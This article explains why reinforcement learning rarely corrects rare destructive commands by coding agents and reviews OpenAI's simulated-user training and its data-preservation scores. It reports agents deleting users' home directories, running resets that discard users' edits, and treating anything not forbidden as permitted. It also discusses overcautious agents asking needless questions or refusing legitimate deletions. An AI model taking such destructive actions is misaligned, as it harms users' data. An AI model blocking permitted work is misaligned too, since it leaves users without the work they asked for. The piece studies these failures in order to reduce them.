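When the error's probability p is 0.2, the slope is −0.16c. When p is one in a million, the slope is about 160,000 times shallower, and that is an average over many training runs. A single run of a million rollouts has a 37% chance of never including the error, in which case the rewards don't directly discourage it.

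Some training methods also discard information by comparing attempts in small groups. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which has the model try each task several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If all 16 attempts in a group succeed and earn the same reward, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

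#### Heavier penalties

Raising the penalty c can make up for a small probability p. A penalty a million times as large would give a one-in-a-million deletion as much weight in the average as an ordinary failure that happens every time. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the increase. If one rollout in a group of 16 deletes the home directory and the other 15 all succeed, its score is −√15, or about −3.9, whether the penalty is one point or a million.

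Without that division, the full penalty causes one very large update. The update also lowers the probability of everything else in the rollout, such as the correct `rm -rf tests/` before the stray `~/`. Developers usually limit the size of updates to keep training stable, which weakens the penalty again.

#### Starting from risky moments

Training can instead start from the point where an earlier run was about to go wrong, as in the restart tests Anthropic uses to measure destructive actions. If the agent acts destructively in 20% of restarts, a group of 16 rollouts contains about three destructive ones on average, and only about 3% of groups contain none. Almost every group therefore has both good and bad behaviour to compare.

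However, one clean-up in five would go wrong during the agent's training, which is more often than in real use. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008) made rare events more common in a simulation, then corrected for the difference so that the system learned how much the events matter at their real frequency. An agent trained without such a correction could become too cautious.

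Restarts help with misjudgements because a misleading situation repeatedly produces the same bad decision. They help much less with slips because the unlikely token would almost never come up again.

#### Averaging only the worst outcomes

Training can also use an objective that ignores most results and concentrates on the worst. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss in the worst fraction q of cases. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000) showed how to calculate it:

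CVaR_q(L) = min over η of { η + E[max(L − η, 0)] / q }

L is the loss, E is the average over all cases, and the best value of η is the loss that separates the worst fraction q of cases from the rest. When q = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average loss.

In an earlier example, one command in 100 wasted ten cents' worth of time and one in a million destroyed something worth $1,000. The choice of q determines which of the two errors the training tries to prevent:

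| Cases included | CVaR | Share of CVaR due to deletions |
|---|---|---|
| All | $0.002 | 50% |
| Worst 1 in 100 | $0.20 | 50% |
| Worst 1 in 10,000 | $10.10 | 99% |
| Worst 1 in 1,000,000 | $1,000 | 100% |

The training software still has to find the worst cases. A batch of 10,000 rollouts with one command each has a 99% chance of containing no deletion error, and the worst result would then be a mistyped option. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and colleagues, 2022) proposes choosing dangerous conditions more often during training. Its method also starts with the ordinary average and gradually narrows the objective to the worst cases, because a system that learns only from its failures can overlook strategies that already work. For an agent, CVaR would therefore work best combined with restarts from risky moments.

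### Training on single decisive tokens

A reward for a whole rollout doesn't identify the token that ruined it. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin and colleagues, December 2024) describes pivotal token search, which looks for individual tokens that sharply change the chance of success:

1. Choose a problem with a checkable answer that the model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.
2. Have the model write an answer.
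3. Estimate the chance of success before and after a stretch of that answer, by letting the model finish many times from each point.
4. If the chance changes by more than a set amount, split the stretch in two and repeat step 3 on each half. Otherwise, discard it.
5. When a stretch that changes the chance enough is down to one token, record that token as pivotal.
6. Build a training pair from the text up to that point, followed by one token that raises the chance of success and one that lowers it.

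The search can miss tokens if one raises the chance of success and a later one in the same stretch lowers it, because the two changes cancel out.

When an agent is choosing between two dated folders, its chance of success might drop from 90% to 5% if it writes the wrong last digit of the date. The training pair would contain only the correct and wrong digits. Pairs of complete answers are less precise, because a good answer can contain harmful tokens that the model recovered from, and training would reinforce those too.

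Phi-4's developers trained on the pairs with direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which raises the probability of an accepted text, a, relative to a rejected one, r:

loss = −ln σ(β[ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) − ln(π(r)/π₀(r))])

Here π is the model's current probability, π₀ is its probability before this training, β is a constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). When training starts, π equals π₀, so the bracket is zero and the slope with respect to the rejected token's logit is β/2, whether the token's probability is one in five or one in ten million. DPO can therefore discourage a very rare token as strongly as a common one, unlike training on average reward.

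The search as Phi-4's developers ran it would almost never find a rare token that makes a command destructive. It covers only tasks that the model completes 20–80% of the time, and a clean-up that succeeds 99.9999% of the time is far outside that range. It also examines only tokens that the model has written, and the model would rarely write the destructive one. A developer could instead write the preference pair by hand. After `plan/`, the accepted token would end the command and the rejected token would be ` ~/`. Raising the logit of the token that ends the command would also make `$HOME` and every other extra argument less likely.

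The pairs would need to cover thousands of projects and include requests where another argument, even one in the home directory, is correct. Otherwise the model could learn to stop too early or to refuse legitimate deletions. No published experiment appears to have tested this on shell commands.

Later methods do this search during reinforcement learning. *Segment Policy Optimization* (2025) uses low-probability tokens to decide where to divide an answer, estimates the chance of success at each boundary, and scores each segment separately. If a rollout included a stray ` ~/`, this would help penalize the right part of the command, but the method can't correct the error until it occurs in a rollout. *CreditFilter*, described earlier, would give such a token almost no weight, because the model assigns nearly all its probability to a single option at that point.

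### OpenAI's training with a simulated user

OpenAI has published more than most developers about training against data loss. It noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made during a task. For example, an agent that finds unexpected changes in a file might run `git reset --hard`, which discards all uncommitted changes to tracked files, including the user's.

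OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained the model to avoid destructive commands. During reinforcement learning, a second model played the user and made edits that conflicted with the agent's work. The agent received a reward if it finished without reverting them. The *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reports the same training for GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI also used it for GPT-5.3-Codex.

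The company also built a test of whether an agent preserves users' changes and avoids destructive actions. A score of 1 is perfect:

| Model | Date of system card | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | November 2025 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | November 2025 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | 0.86 |
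| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 0.83 |

The test deliberately puts conflicting changes in the agents' way, so these scores don't measure how often agents destroy data in ordinary use. The cards also don't give the number of test cases, so a difference as small as 0.88 versus 0.86 may be due to chance.

The rise can't be attributed to training alone. The largest increase came with GPT-5.3-Codex, when OpenAI also added instructions to Codex CLI telling the model to clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) later acknowledged that the company had tested and released earlier models with extra prompting to prevent overwrites. None of the cards compares two versions of the same model, one trained with the simulated user and one without.

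OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting data even when it isn't given the extra prompting to be cautious. In the July comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.88, slightly below its April result. The two smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, scored 0.81 and 0.73. If GPT-5.5 still had the extra prompting, which the card doesn't specify, that would explain part of its lead. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed building the protection into the model but called this "a scary place to see performance going backwards".

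#### Undoing only its own work

Leaving the user's edits alone is easier than separating them from the agent's own. If a user asks an agent to undo everything it did in the past three hours, the agent has to recognise which changes were its own. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.4 Thinking to revert its own changes after long rollouts while protecting the simulated user's work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) introduced two scores for difficult cases of this kind, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) added the next model:

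| Model | Perfect reversion | User's work preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex did much better than its predecessor on the first test but worse on both of these. Whatever it had learned about leaving conflicting edits alone didn't carry over to undoing its own work. The scores rose only after OpenAI trained specifically for the new situation, which suggests that training against one kind of data loss doesn't necessarily prevent another. Even GPT-5.5 failed to preserve the user's work in 43% of these difficult cases.

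### GPT-5.6 and the August fixes

Before the July deletions, OpenAI's simulations had found that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher rate of severe unwanted actions. OpenAI suspects that this came partly from the model's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings, and found that instructions emphasising persistence could make the problem worse. It attributes misaligned behaviour in coding generally to the model's eagerness to finish and to its treating anything the user hasn't clearly forbidden as permitted. The company advised users to supervise the model, particularly during long tasks.

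Training a model to maximise average reward could encourage this behaviour. If finishing a task earns a point and training seldom includes a case where persistence destroys something, trying one more workaround will usually increase the model's reward. OpenAI hasn't reported that this happened to Sol, but we would expect it from the mathematics of rare errors.

After the `$HOME` deletions, OpenAI first promised changes outside the model. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux's list from July: an updated developer message (standing instructions to the model), guidance towards safer permission modes, and additional safeguards in the harness. Sottiaux also promised a detailed post-mortem.

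Secondhand reports describe what followed. According to Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, OpenAI made three changes:

- It instructed Codex not to reuse system environment variables such as `$HOME`.
- It improved the automatic checks on high-risk deletion commands.
- It added reinforcement learning to discourage destructive behaviour.

Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), an August 20 briefing that relies on The Decoder, reports that Codex now verifies the target of every deletion command and that OpenAI blocked one way of turning on full access by accident, but it doesn't mention the training. Neither summary reproduces OpenAI's own statement or gives deletion rates from before and after the changes, so readers can't tell from them which change helped most.

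The first instruction should help even if the model keeps making the same mistake. With a new variable, the command that lacks a semicolon becomes:

`SCRATCH=/tmp/t rm -rf "$SCRATCH"`

Bash still expands the variable too early, but `SCRATCH` has no earlier value, so `rm` receives an empty name and deletes nothing. The protection disappears if the command ends in `"$SCRATCH"/*`, which would expand to everything in the root directory. A check on the expanded path would catch that version.

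GPT-6 Astra's better results in tests by OpenAI don't isolate the effect of the August training, because Astra is a different model.

### Does the training reduce slips?

The simulated user mainly trains an agent's judgement. An agent that reverts someone's edits has usually decided that they are errors or that it may discard them. One of OpenAI's findings supports this reading. In a version of the data-destruction test, a monitor that read only the models' reasoning did much better with Sol than with GPT-5.5 because Sol described planned deletions and reversions more explicitly. Actions that appear in the plan aren't slips, though OpenAI cautions that the result doesn't necessarily mean Sol deleted or reverted more often.

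Training is also well suited to correcting errors that come from unexpected shell behavior. A model that is wrong about when Bash expands `$HOME` will write the faulty command often enough for reinforcement learning to correct it, provided the command runs in a real shell on a disposable computer. A simulated shell could expand the variable incorrectly in the same way, and training would then reward the error.

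A stray `~/` that destroyed the simulated user's work would also lose the reward, but such slips would be too rare to teach the model much. Training might still reduce them indirectly, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate probability on fewer tokens. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that entropy fell sharply early in training unless they took steps to prevent it. Lower entropy would have much the same effect as a lower temperature, reducing slips but making any wrong choice the model already favoured more likely.

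OpenAI's published scores can't separate these effects, but the company could measure them from the model's probabilities. It could check, across thousands of projects, how much the training changed the probability of ` ~/` after `plan/`, and of ` ~/data` when the plan wrongly calls that folder temporary. If only the second probability fell, the training would have improved the model's judgement without reducing its slips.

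### The cost in needless questions

An agent can avoid every destructive action by doing nothing, so an avoidance score should be reported with a measure of useful work. The GPT-5.6 card includes a score for completing a difficult task without overwriting protected data. GPT-5.5 and Sol both scored 0.44, Terra 0.37 and Luna 0.32. In another 44% of cases, GPT-5.5 avoided overwriting data but failed the task, as did Sol in another 39%. In some of those cases the agent may have stopped to ask an unnecessary question, and in others it may have written faulty code.

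Asking is worthwhile when the expected loss from a wrong deletion is greater than the cost of the interruption. If p is the chance that the deletion is wrong, c is the cost of a wrong deletion, and a is the cost of asking, the agent should ask when:

p > a / c

If a mistake would cost $1,000 and an interruption costs ten cents, the agent should ask the user first when the chance of a mistake is above one in 10,000. If the training penalty treats the loss as $10 million, the threshold falls to one in 100 million, and the agent will ask before almost every deletion. A user with 1,000 deletions a year would face about 1,000 questions and might stop reading them. Training on risky moments without correcting for how often they occur has a similar effect, because it makes the agent overestimate the chance of a mistake.

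OpenAI treats needless questions as a fault, and one of its test environments checks whether agents ask for permission when the task is clear and no rule requires them to ask. Since GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI has trained its models to follow a written confirmation policy during computer use instead of one fixed rule learned in training. Developers can adjust this policy without retraining the model, for example to require confirmation for deletions in a shared database but not in a temporary folder.

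Asking the user more questions does little to prevent slips, because the model can still add a stray `~/` when it writes the command after the user answers.
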